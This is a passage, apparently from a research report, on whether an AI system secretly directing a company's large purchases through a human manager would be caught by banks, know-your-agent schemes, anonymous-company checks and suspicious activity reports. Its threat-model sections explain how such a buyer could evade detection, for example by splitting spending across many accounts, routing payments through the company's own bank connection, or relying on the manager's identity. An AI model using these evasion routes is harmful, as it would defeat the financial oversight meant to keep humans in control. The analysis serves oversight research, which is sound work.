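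That growth started from almost nothing. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put agents' share of the day's orders at about one in 6,150. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) put total American online spending on Cyber Monday, three days later, at $15.6 billion. If agents placed the same share of orders that day, and their orders were about twice the usual size, they spent between $5 million and $6 million of that total.

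Forter can also count only the agents it recognises. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Forter began to detect Muse's orders on 21 September, almost two weeks after the launch. Forter presumably counts any agent it doesn't recognise as a human shopper, so the true number of agent orders may be higher.

Another estimate is about 25 times as large. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports research, cited by Mastercard, which found that agents mediated 0.4 percent of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2 percent of their value. These shares imply that the average agent purchase is half the size of an ordinary one, whereas Forter found it to be more than twice the size. The two estimates almost certainly measure different things, and "mediated" may well include purchases that a person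 completed after an agent helped. Visa handles 281 billion transactions a year, and its chief executive said in October that agent purchases would remain "very small" relative to its business through the next financial year.

Figures for web traffic are larger still, but they count visits rather than purchases. Adobe found that visits to shops from AI services were up 91 percent from a year earlier. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic.

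Sellers' forecasts and the sales they credit to AI should be kept separate from counts of orders placed by agents. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, expected $75.8 billion of "AI-driven" sales in the week of Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* credits AI with that sum in the same season when Forter saw about one two-hundredth of this year's agent orders. The $262 billion figure makes sense only if it includes sales in which AI only recommended something. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts that agents could handle up to $5 trillion of consumer spending in 2030, while other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that.

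Almost every agent purchase in these counts was made for a person who had connected their own card. The example company's orders for transformers would look nothing like these purchases. The closest match to its orders is the automatic payment of suppliers' invoices, which Visa expects to be among the first uses of AI agents to catch on commercially. If Visa is right, it will soon be ordinary for a company's software to pay suppliers without a clerk.

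### Know your agent

Banks and shops have long treated automation as a sign of fraud. Their software treats a purchase as suspicious if it comes from a cloud server at 3 a.m. with no trace of a person using the website. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), the chief technology officer of the payments firm FinteqHub explains that such a purchase is routine for an AI agent. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a June warning from two industry leaders that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

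Payment companies are responding with "know your agent" schemes, which check an agent's identity and whether a customer has authorised it to make this payment. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, as framing the questions this way: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

Several firms were testing such schemes in late 2026. In one pilot, a buyer's agent starts paying an invoice that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which collects payments for suppliers, uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and the buyer's payment provider, BILL, then completes the payment. In another, the South Korean company Hyundai Card let an agent manage a euro balance at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card signed a digital mandate setting out what the agent could do. When the agent requested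 a currency trade, Kinexys checked its identity and compared the request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refuse it or pass it to a human.

Through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working on a common framework so that an agent recognised by one network will be recognisable to the others. All this is at an early stage. In the last week of November, only 20 percent of agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol, and most of the rest presumably went through the checkout pages that people use.

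PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, officials on opposite sides of the world raised concerns about how to keep financial institutions accountable for the agents they deploy and how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. The International Monetary Fund observed in April that an agent may give different responses to the same prompt, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability.

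British law is unclear about when an AI agent has authority to make a payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a defence and security think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which a fraudster tricks a small firm's agent into paying the wrong account. A payment counts as authorised if the payer consented to it, including in advance. It is unclear under the rules whether an owner who told the agent to settle invoices consented to this payment, because the drafters assumed that a person makes the decision.

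These concerns would not cover the example company. A know-your-agent check starts only when an agent identifies itself as one. If the company's purchasing system sends instructions through the company's own bank connection, as payroll programs do, the bank receives an order from its customer and has no agent to check. Even if the company declared its agent, the agent would pass, because the manager would have signed a genuine mandate on the company's behalf and the agent would be acting within it. The check establishes that the agent acts for the company, but not who directs the company. That question falls to the bank's customer checks, which would identify only the manager.

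These schemes could do more about an owner who gave an AI system a budget and stopped reading its messages. If his mandate expired every few months, he would have to look at the purchases again, or at least sign for them. The AI system might still choose the purchases, but a named person would have had a recent chance to stop them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose someone built a test for AI-directed accounts that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. (Both figures are invented.) Suppose also that the country has 10 million business accounts, of which 100 are AI-directed.

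The test catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,999,900 ordinary accounts, which is about 100,000 false positives, or alarms raised by legitimate customers. Only one alarm in about 1,100 is true. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (targets × catch rate) ÷ (targets × catch rate + others × false-alarm rate)

The result is so poor because the base rate, the share of accounts that the test is meant to catch, is only one in 100,000. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 percent would add only ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the test would have to flag no more than about nine in every million ordinary accounts.

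Checking 100,000 alarms at an hour each would take about 50 people working for a year, which the country's banks could afford. Telling the true alarms from the false ones would be harder. An analyst who opens a file sees invoices, a building and a manager who answers the telephone, and about 1,100 of the files that look like this are innocent for each one that is not. She has probably never seen a true case, so she may not recognise one.

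A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would leave 81 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and a third such test would leave 73 true alarms and about 10 false ones. In practice the mistakes are related. The ordinary companies that the first test flags resemble an AI-directed one, perhaps because they are new, fast-growing and vague about their owners, and the same features will make the second test flag them too. To come close to the full benefit, the second test needs a different kind of evidence, such as a visit or a conversation with the company's engineers.

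Now suppose that the monitor looks only at very large buyers. Among them is one AI-directed company, along with 1,000 legitimate companies of comparable size. The test is no better than before, but its results are much more useful:

| AI-directed buyers | Legitimate buyers compared | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,999,900 | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
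| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 1 | about 1 in 2 |

Larger purchases are easier to detect mainly because fewer companies make them. A $100 million payment is not inherently more suspicious than a $1 million one. An investigator could also visit every company if there were eleven alarms, but not if there were 100,000. Making the comparison group ten times smaller raises the share of true alarms as much as cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, and it doesn't require knowing how an AI buyer behaves.

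The gain depends on someone assembling the comparison group, which a single bank usually can't do. It may have only two or three customers that build data centres, too few for it to know what is normal. A federal agency could compare them across banks, but it would need a reason to do so. The false-alarm rate among large companies could also be well above 1 percent, because big legitimate buyers often have complicated ownership and some data-centre developers conceal who they are when they buy land. If the rate were 5 percent, with 1,000 legitimate buyers, only about one alarm in 57 would be true.

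The table also assumes that a target exists. If none does, every alarm is false, and investigators who have visited eleven innocent companies a year for five years will begin to expect the next one to be innocent too.

### One large account or a hundred small ones

If size exposes a buyer, splitting its spending among many accounts should hide it. If an AI system spends $100 million evenly through 100 companies, each company's account spends only $1 million, which places it among millions of accounts instead of 1,000.

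But each account also adds a chance of discovery. If each of 100 accounts has an independent 1 percent chance of being noticed in a given period, the chance that at least one is noticed is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, by the same calculation as for the company's contractors and employees. With 10 accounts, it is about 10 percent.

It is a strong assumption that accounts are flagged independently, because the same few software systems may screen many of them. Suppose one screening system in ten is sensitive to the pattern these accounts share and has a 10 percent chance of flagging each one, while the other nine systems never flag them. The average chance per account is still 1 percent. But if a single system screens all 100 accounts, the chance that at least one is flagged is only about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten the bank uses a system that never flags them. Spreading the accounts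 over many banks with different software brings the chance back towards 63 percent.

A shared feature can also help investigators find the buyer's other accounts. If the same manager's name is on every account, investigators who suspect him could find all of them, because banks would search their records for his name under section 314(a). If each company has its own manager, that search finds only one account, but the AI system depends on 100 people, any of whom may reveal what it is doing.

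A bank that flags one account may not expose the whole operation. It sees a software company with $1 million of spending, but not that the account is one of 100. It may accept the company's explanation, or close the account and leave the other 99 running. If it reports the account, the report joins a queue that, by the figures above, holds more than a thousand false alarms for each true one. The 63 percent is therefore the chance of reaching the second of the five stages of detection, and the chance of reaching the fifth could be much smaller.

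Splitting purchases also has practical limits. A hundred companies can rent servers separately, but they would find it difficult to divide the construction of a data centre, which needs a single site and a single grid connection. The small comparison group still applies to the purchases that are hardest to divide.

### When banks report too much

A bank can respond to all this uncertainty by reporting nearly everything. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how penalties could push it into doing so. His model has one bank, one government and one money transfer, and it runs as follows:

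1. The transfer is either legitimate or money laundering, and laundering is the less likely.
2. The bank can pay to examine the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, which is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it some staff time.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report. It then decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank had filed no report, the bank pays a fine. The bank pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

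With no fine, or a very small one, the bank doesn't bother to examine transfers. With a moderate fine it examines them and reports only those with a high signal, which is what the government wants. With a large fine it starts to worry about the transfers that look innocent, since a few of them will turn out to be laundering. It reports those too as soon as the fine exceeds this level:

highest useful fine = cost of a report ÷ (chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering × chance that the government proves it)

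Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report costs $100, that one innocent-looking transfer in 1,000 is laundering, and that the government would prove one such case in 100. The limit is then a fine of $10 million. Takáts cites fines of $24 million for Arab Bank, $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth. The comparison is rough because real penalties cover failings across many transactions, while the model's fine is for one.

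Above the limit, the bank reports every transfer, so a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than any other. Prosecutions fall back to the level they would have been at with no reports, even though the bank has paid to examine and report every transfer. Takáts called this rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue falling once tax rates are too high.

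Under this formula, if software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1, the highest useful fine falls from $10 million to $100,000, so cheaper reporting makes over-reporting more likely. Takáts foresaw this and suggested charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He also argued that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. A bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine is enough to keep it careful.

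Takáts's evidence from the United States is consistent with his model but doesn't prove it. Total fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts described the evidence as scattered.

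A later study with better data, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found less cause for concern. It compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce more useful reports, at least at the levels Italian inspectors apply. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which fines help until they pass the limit, and suggests Italy had not passed it.

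The model also treats a report as a yes or no, whereas an actual SAR names people and describes what happened, and investigators can search the reports years later. Excess reports therefore make information harder to find without destroying it, though that helps only an official who already has a name to search for.

A bank risks a fine for missing money laundering, but no American rule makes it liable simply for failing to notice that an AI system chooses a customer's purchases. In Takáts's terms, the fine for that mistake is zero, so the bank has no reason to pay for a test that would detect the example company. As a precaution, the bank may still report the company, along with many other customers whose payments look slightly odd. Heavier fines for missed laundering would make such a report more likely, but an official would also have more reports to read before reaching it.

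## Field experiments and undercover tests of identity checks

A customer usually needs a company before opening a bank account, and the bank can monitor payments only after it accepts the customer. Someone should ask who the owner is at both steps. Researchers and government auditors have tested whether this happens by requesting companies, bank accounts and restricted goods themselves and counting the responses.

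### Asking for an anonymous company

Company-formation firms register companies for customers, often within days and for as little as a few hundred dollars. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standards, the authorities must be able to find out who owns a company. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue in *Global Shell Games* that, in practice, the authorities can do so only if the firm that formed the company kept proof of its customer's identity. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers tested whether firms ask for that proof. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what identity documents they would have to supply. Nearly half of the firms were American.

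Each firm received an email from a randomly assigned customer. The low-risk customer came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Another customer advised on government procurement in a country known for corruption. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. Other versions of the email mentioned the identification rules, warned of penalties for breaking them, or offered extra payment for confidentiality. Because random assignment makes the groups of firms alike on average, any large difference between their replies must come from the email.

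The researchers sorted the results into five groups:

- Compliant: the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document.
- Partly compliant: it asked for some identification, but nothing certified.
- Non-compliant: it offered a company and asked for no identification.
- Refusal: it declined the business.
- No response.

Two people scored every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. "Non-compliant" means that a reply did not meet the international standard. The United States, like many countries, did not regulate these firms, so an American firm that asked for no identification may well have broken no law.

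Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Findley and colleagues also calculated the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an anonymous company. This is 1 divided by the share of all approaches, including unanswered ones, that drew a non-compliant reply, so a share of 5 percent means 20 approaches.

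| Location of firms | Approaches per anonymous company |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Developed countries | 7.8 |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 |

Tax havens, which have the worst reputation for secrecy, did best by a wide margin. Poor countries also did better than rich ones. The researchers concluded from this that the checks can't be very expensive and that rich countries are unwilling to enforce them. The American figure looks respectable only because 77 percent of the approaches in that sample got no answer. Among the American replies, 41.5 percent required no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 American firms asked for a certified document.

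All of this took place by email, which would suit an AI buyer because nobody had to appear in person. A failed attempt also had little consequence for the customer. A few firms threatened to go to the police, but a customer whose request was ignored or declined could usually try another firm.

### Whether suspicious customers met more questions

Under the "risk-based approach" that governs these checks, riskier customers should face more scrutiny. The next table gives the results for three customers in the international sample, as shares of all approaches made.

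| Customer | No response | Refusal | Compliant | Partly compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The customer who seemed to pose a corruption risk was offered an anonymous company as often as the low-risk customer. The customer who seemed to pose a terrorism risk received fewer offers, mainly because fewer firms replied.

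The corruption risk lowered the compliant share almost entirely because fewer firms replied. Among firms that did reply, 34 percent asked the low-risk customer for certified identification and 33 percent asked the corrupt-looking one. Findley and colleagues found the drop particularly worrying, which seems too harsh given these similar rates, though treating both customers alike is still a failure of the risk-based approach.

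Their claim that many firms can be bribed is also weaker than it sounds. When the customer offered to pay extra, the share of firms that complied with the rules fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but the share offering an anonymous company also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent (a difference that could be chance), so offering more money did not make anonymity easier to get. Telling firms about the rules made little difference, so ignorance of them was probably not the problem. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, did reduce anonymous offers in the United States, from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) found that mentioning legal penalties made firms elsewhere less likely to reply and less likely to comply.

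The example company's manager would look like the low-risk customer. If firms barely react to a procurement consultant from a very corrupt country who wants confidentiality, they are unlikely to react to an American businessman whose only oddity is that he doesn't choose what his company buys.

### Ten years of stricter rules

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which governments tightened the rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The second had just over 5,400 approaches.

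| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A customer needed about 10 approaches to get an anonymous company in the second round, compared with 11 in the first. Findley and colleagues suggest that things may have got worse, though the change may be too small to rely on much. However, refusals rose, and a refusal also keeps the customer from getting a company. The share of approaches that met either a refusal or a request for some identification barely changed, from 30.4 percent in the first round to 29.2 percent in the second.

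The two samples are also hard to compare. The researchers searched more thoroughly for firms the second time and may have included more that serve only domestic customers. Some firms from the first round had gone out of business. The scoring could also have missed an improvement, because it counted only the documents that firms requested, while the decade's main reform was the public ownership register. However, the registers of that time also accepted entries without proof, including a British entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in Heaven.

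The same paper compares countries' laws with what their firms did in the first round. Firms complied better where the law was stricter, but differences in the law accounted for only about a sixth of the differences in behaviour (r² = 0.17). The paper calls this relationship relatively strong, which overstates it. Among the major centres, the United States stood out because its firms did much worse than its laws would suggest.

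### Asking banks for an account

An anonymous company is little use for large purchases until it has a bank account, and banks face much heavier regulation than company-formation firms. In the conference paper *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested about 5,000 banks, including the head office of every bank connected to SWIFT, the messaging network for international transfers. They made 15,563 requests for a business account. They also approached about 7,000 intermediaries, firms that set up companies and help them get accounts.

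This time the companies were real. The researchers had set up a dozen, and they varied three things at random:

- Where the company came from: Australia or New Zealand as the low-risk baseline, the United States, the United Kingdom, a tax haven, a country with a corruption problem, or Pakistan, to suggest a risk of terrorist financing.
- What the email added: nothing, a mention of the rules or of penalties, or a statement that the owner wanted secrecy and would not disclose his identity.
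- How much business the company had done: more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years.

Banks answered 3,532 of the requests, or 22.7 percent. Most of the variations made no significant difference to whether they refused, asked for the owner's identification or offered an account without it. Only the owner who demanded secrecy and the entities from Pakistan clearly drew more refusals. The Pakistani result is hard to interpret because one of the two entities was a trust, and the researchers told the banks that the other, a company, was still not fully registered after two years. Some banks may have refused for that reason alone. Companies from Australia and New Zealand got more replies than those from every other place, including Britain and the United States, so risk alone can't explain the difference.

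Findley and colleagues describe the effects of even their strongest risk profiles as small. The 116 scholars they surveyed beforehand had expected many more effects, and larger ones. The intermediaries reacted to risk even less than the banks did. Findley and colleagues' *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* combines the approaches to intermediaries with the second round of requests for companies, 18,710 in all. About 70 percent got no answer, 15 percent were refused and 11 percent led to a request for identification. Between 4 and 7 percent led to an offer with no request for identification, depending on which of the paper's totals is right.

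The size of the customer's business made no significant difference either. If the researchers divided their requests equally among the three sums, each sum appeared in about 5,200 requests, probably enough to detect a two-percentage-point difference in the reply rate. However, even $30 million over five years is only $6 million a year, so the test covers the example company's first year of spending but not the later $100 million.

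In their summary of the published article *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman weigh three explanations for their results. If banks balanced risk against profit, they would have turned away risky customers and welcomed big ones, but they did neither. Behavioural economics fits some of the results but predicts larger effects than were found in some cases. The researchers favour the third explanation, that banks follow "organizational scripts", fixed routines that staff apply to everyone. If they are right, a bank's checks depend very little on who the customer is, and a customer that can satisfy the checklist will be accepted.

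The most important result for an AI principal is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say the documents had to be the owner's. In those cases, a passport from the company's representative would have been enough, and the example company's manager could supply one.

### Silence and unopened accounts

Most of the emails in all these experiments went unanswered, and if silence was a quiet refusal, the checks work much better than the replies suggest. The researchers tested this in both studies. After the first round of *Global Shell Games*, they sent a harmless question to every firm that had not replied, asking only whether it was still in business and helping customers. More than 90 percent did not answer that either. Before the bank experiment, they sent all the banks a similar enquiry, and about 25 percent replied, only slightly more than later answered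 the requests for an account. They also telephoned 95 of the silent banks and failed to reach more than three quarters of them.

Most of the non-response, but not all of it, was unrelated to the customer. In the first experiment, the terrorism profile raised non-response by 13 percentage points over the low-risk profile. Because the emails were randomly assigned, that increase must be a reaction to the customer. It is also larger than any change in open refusals, which suggests that firms that notice something tend not to reply. It is unknown whether any of them told the authorities.

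A second objection is that most approaches ended with an email about documents, before anyone formed a company or opened an account. A firm that asks for nothing at first may ask for a passport when the customer comes to sign, and a bank that seems satisfied may run further checks before it lets money move. The researchers sent follow-up questions when a reply left the requirements unclear, and Sharman had bought anonymous companies in a smaller, earlier study, so at least some offers in this market are genuine. But the experiments measure what firms say they will require, and actual practice could be stricter.

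They also end before monitoring begins, so they do not show how often a bank would notice what a customer later spends.

### Undercover purchases by government auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has bought restricted goods undercover. Kutz (2009) testified in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* that GAO investigators had tried to obtain 12 types of export-controlled equipment from American manufacturers and distributors. They bought 10, borrowed one, and confirmed with the seller that they could have bought the last, which cost more than $7,500. They then posted harmless copies of some items abroad, and no American official inspected the parcels. One seller had run a public-records check on the fictitious buyer and found nothing suspicious.

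The sellers had broken no rule, because the law restricted exports and did not require sellers to check buyers inside the United States. A seller could still be liable if he had reason to know that the goods were going abroad. Kutz concluded that the government had to stop such purchases at the source, but he did not formally recommend changing the law.

Radioactive material is harder to buy because the buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licences in its place. GAO has tested this system three times.

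In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained a licence and, according to PBS (2007), ordered 45 gauges containing radioactive material before cancelling the orders. In reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the radiation from a bomb made with such devices to that of a CAT scan (NRC, 2007). But it also began to visit new applicants or make them come in person. World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC* reports that the commission suspended the licensing programme when it learned of the test. That December it began requiring fingerprints and criminal background checks for people with access to larger quantities of radioactive material, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008).

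The second test, in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), involved three applications from fictitious companies. Officials who visited the premises stopped two of the applications. In the third case, the official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining key parts of the business and granted a licence. Investigators then got sellers to commit to supplying a dangerous quantity of material. The commission told a senator in its *Response to Requests for Information* that it had written to the 37 states that issue licences and given staff more training. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

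In the third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators ordered material from two sellers. Both accepted payment and shipped the material, which GAO sent back on arrival. GAO asked for stricter checks at the point of sale and more secure licences. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on a draft rule, so it lapsed. GAO still listed both requests as open in March 2026. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that the commission had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations received since 2012.

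Three applications, one of them successful, are too few to estimate how often the checks fail. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent. The two refusals are still informative because they came from officials who visited in person. A visit can expose a company that has no actual business, but the example company has one.

GAO's purchases were also cheap. A high-voltage switch with both medical and nuclear uses cost $735, and the manufacturer was willing to quote a price for up to 100 more. That price request was the closest any of these tests came to a large order.

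### The ethics of deceiving the checkers

Researchers normally need people's consent to study them, but none of the firms and banks in the academic experiments had agreed to take part. In the first experiment, the researchers also lied about who they were. Findley and colleagues argue in *Global Shell Games* that deception is acceptable when it burdens the subjects little, causes them no pain, brings significant benefits and is the only way to do the research. The last condition is easy to accept here, since a firm that breaks the rules is unlikely to admit it in a survey. The researchers had the approval of a university ethics board, bought no companies and destroyed all information that could identify a firm or its staff. They estimated that a reply took three to five minutes to write, so the roughly 2,800 replies in the first round would have taken between 140 and 230 hours in total.

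The researchers were more careful with the banks, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. Research assistants wrote under their own names on behalf of real companies, described business that one of the researchers had really done, and had a sincere interest in opening accounts, but they didn't mention that the request was part of a study. In their summary of *Banking bad?*, Findley and colleagues defend such work as "studying up", research that holds rich and powerful actors to account. This argument suits an international bank better than an intermediary, which may be one person. GAO told the equipment sellers afterwards who the buyer had been, whereas the firms in the first academic experiment heard only that the customer no longer needed a company.

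The same constraints help explain why nobody has run the experiment that would matter most for AI-directed acquisition, in which a customer with a hidden principal opens an account and then spends heavily. The plan for the bank study included opening several accounts and moving money between them, but the owner was one of the researchers, and any bank that asked could find that out. A researcher who may not lie to a bank can't hide a principal if the bank asks whom the customer is acting for, and few universities would spend $100 million on such a test.

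## What suspicious activity reports record and what follows from them

Once a bank has accepted the example company, its software can check the company's payments for years, so the bank has many more chances to notice something suspicious than it did before opening the account. But information about a suspicious payment passes through several people before it is available to officials, who then usually have to search for it.

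### From an alert to a report

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024, describes how a large American bank monitors payments. Software checks transactions against rules that banks call scenarios. One scenario might flag large cash deposits by a business, and another might flag transfers to certain countries. A transaction that fits a scenario produces an alert. An analyst then decides whether the transaction is suspicious and, if so, sends it for further investigation or for a suspicious activity report (SAR). Branch staff can also start the process by referring a customer who seems odd.

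Suppose the example company wires $40 million for land and the software raises an alert. The analyst can look up the seller and ask the manager for the purchase contract. If the contract explains the payment, she closes the alert.

Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Banks have changed their software since then, but nothing suggests that most alerts now lead to reports.

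Filing a SAR does not oblige the bank to stop the payments. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), also about TD Bank, describes a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. In October 2018, TD's investigators asked for the firm's accounts to be closed. The bank filed SARs on the firm but let it keep trading without restriction until July 2019.

### Reports that wait for a name

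In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, together about 72,000 a day. Officials searched the collected reports 63.9 million times. They ran about 2.5 million of these searches through FinCEN's own search tool and the rest on systems that certain federal agencies connect to the data.

There were more than twice as many searches as new reports, but this ratio doesn't show how often each report was read, because a single search covers reports from many years and may find nothing. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) explains that investigators typically search all types of report at once, using a name, date of birth or other identifying detail of a person they are already looking into.

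Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period, mostly just once. This figure can overstate or understate use, because it counts every report in a batch download of 5,000 but not those an investigator reads only in summary on the results page. It also omits searches on agencies' own systems. When GAO included most of those systems for 2023, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports that year.

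The reports that officials did open show how much depends on names:

| Parties named in the cash report | Reports filed, 2014–23 | Share accessed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 164.3 million | 2.3% |
| 6 to 50 | 3.0 million | 4.3% |
| More than 50 | 80,000 | 52.4% |

A report with more names on it matches more searches. Officials open the reports with the most names for that reason, rather than because they are especially informative. Some officials told GAO that these reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

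SARs probably get more attention, because someone at a bank has already judged the activity in each one suspicious. But about 13,000 are filed a day, and reading them all at ten minutes each would be full-time work for roughly 450 people. A government could afford that, and software could do the first reading for much less. Investigating the reports would cost more than reading them, because someone would have to request records and interview people to find out which customers had done anything wrong. By the earlier arithmetic, very few of those customers would be AI-directed.

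FinCEN sometimes studies reports in bulk. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* analyses 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 for shared features. Money transfer firms and similar businesses filed 97 percent of them, and in most of those the filer could not verify any family tie between sender and recipient. This kind of analysis doesn't need a suspect's name, so FinCEN could also apply it to fast-growing companies whose owners nobody can identify. But the smuggling analysts knew which crime they were studying, and the filers had already described signs of it. Banks have no comparable description of an AI-directed company.

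### How many investigations begin with a report

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal year 2025. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 88.6 percent of the investigations they opened that year had at least one BSA report on the main subject, but only 11.7 percent originated from a BSA report. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a SAR, which is about one in ten of all the investigations opened.

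The 88.6 percent figure covers people whom an investigator already suspects. It suggests that an agent interested in the example company's manager would have a good chance of finding something on file. It probably overstates that chance, because two-thirds of the investigations had a cash report on the main subject, and the example company doesn't use cash. Tax investigators also deal with many people who hide cash income. FinCEN found links to SARs or cash reports in 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism.

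The 11.7 percent is more relevant to an unknown buyer, because nobody is investigating that buyer yet. It shows that a report can start a case. It doesn't give the chance that a report on the example company would start one, because it is a share of investigations, not of reports. The tax investigators could begin every case with a SAR and still leave nearly all of the 4.8 million reports uninvestigated. Neither percentage gives the chance that a hidden buyer is reported in the first place, which would require knowing how many hidden buyers there are.

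Guy Ficco, the head of the IRS investigators, called Bank Secrecy Act data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in the ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), but his agency's figures support "sometimes" better than "often". In FinCEN's user survey, 86 percent of respondents said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. This is weak evidence for Ficco's claim, because a respondent could say so after a single case. FinCEN also warns that low response rates may limit the survey's value.

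### What share of reports leads to action

Nobody publishes the share of SARs that American officials act on, but FBI data give a rough lower estimate. In fiscal year 2025, subjects in five FBI investigative programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs, equal to 0.4 percent of the SARs filed that year. This figure covers only one agency and leaves out reports that may prove useful later.

Two older studies give higher figures. In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up a median of 4 percent of their SARs. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about 10 percent of European reports further, a share unchanged since 2006. The banks' figure is probably too low, because a bank learns of official interest only when someone contacts it. The European figure may not apply to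 the United States, where the rules and agencies differ. Both studies are too old to describe present practice, but they agree with the newer evidence that most reports lead to no visible action.

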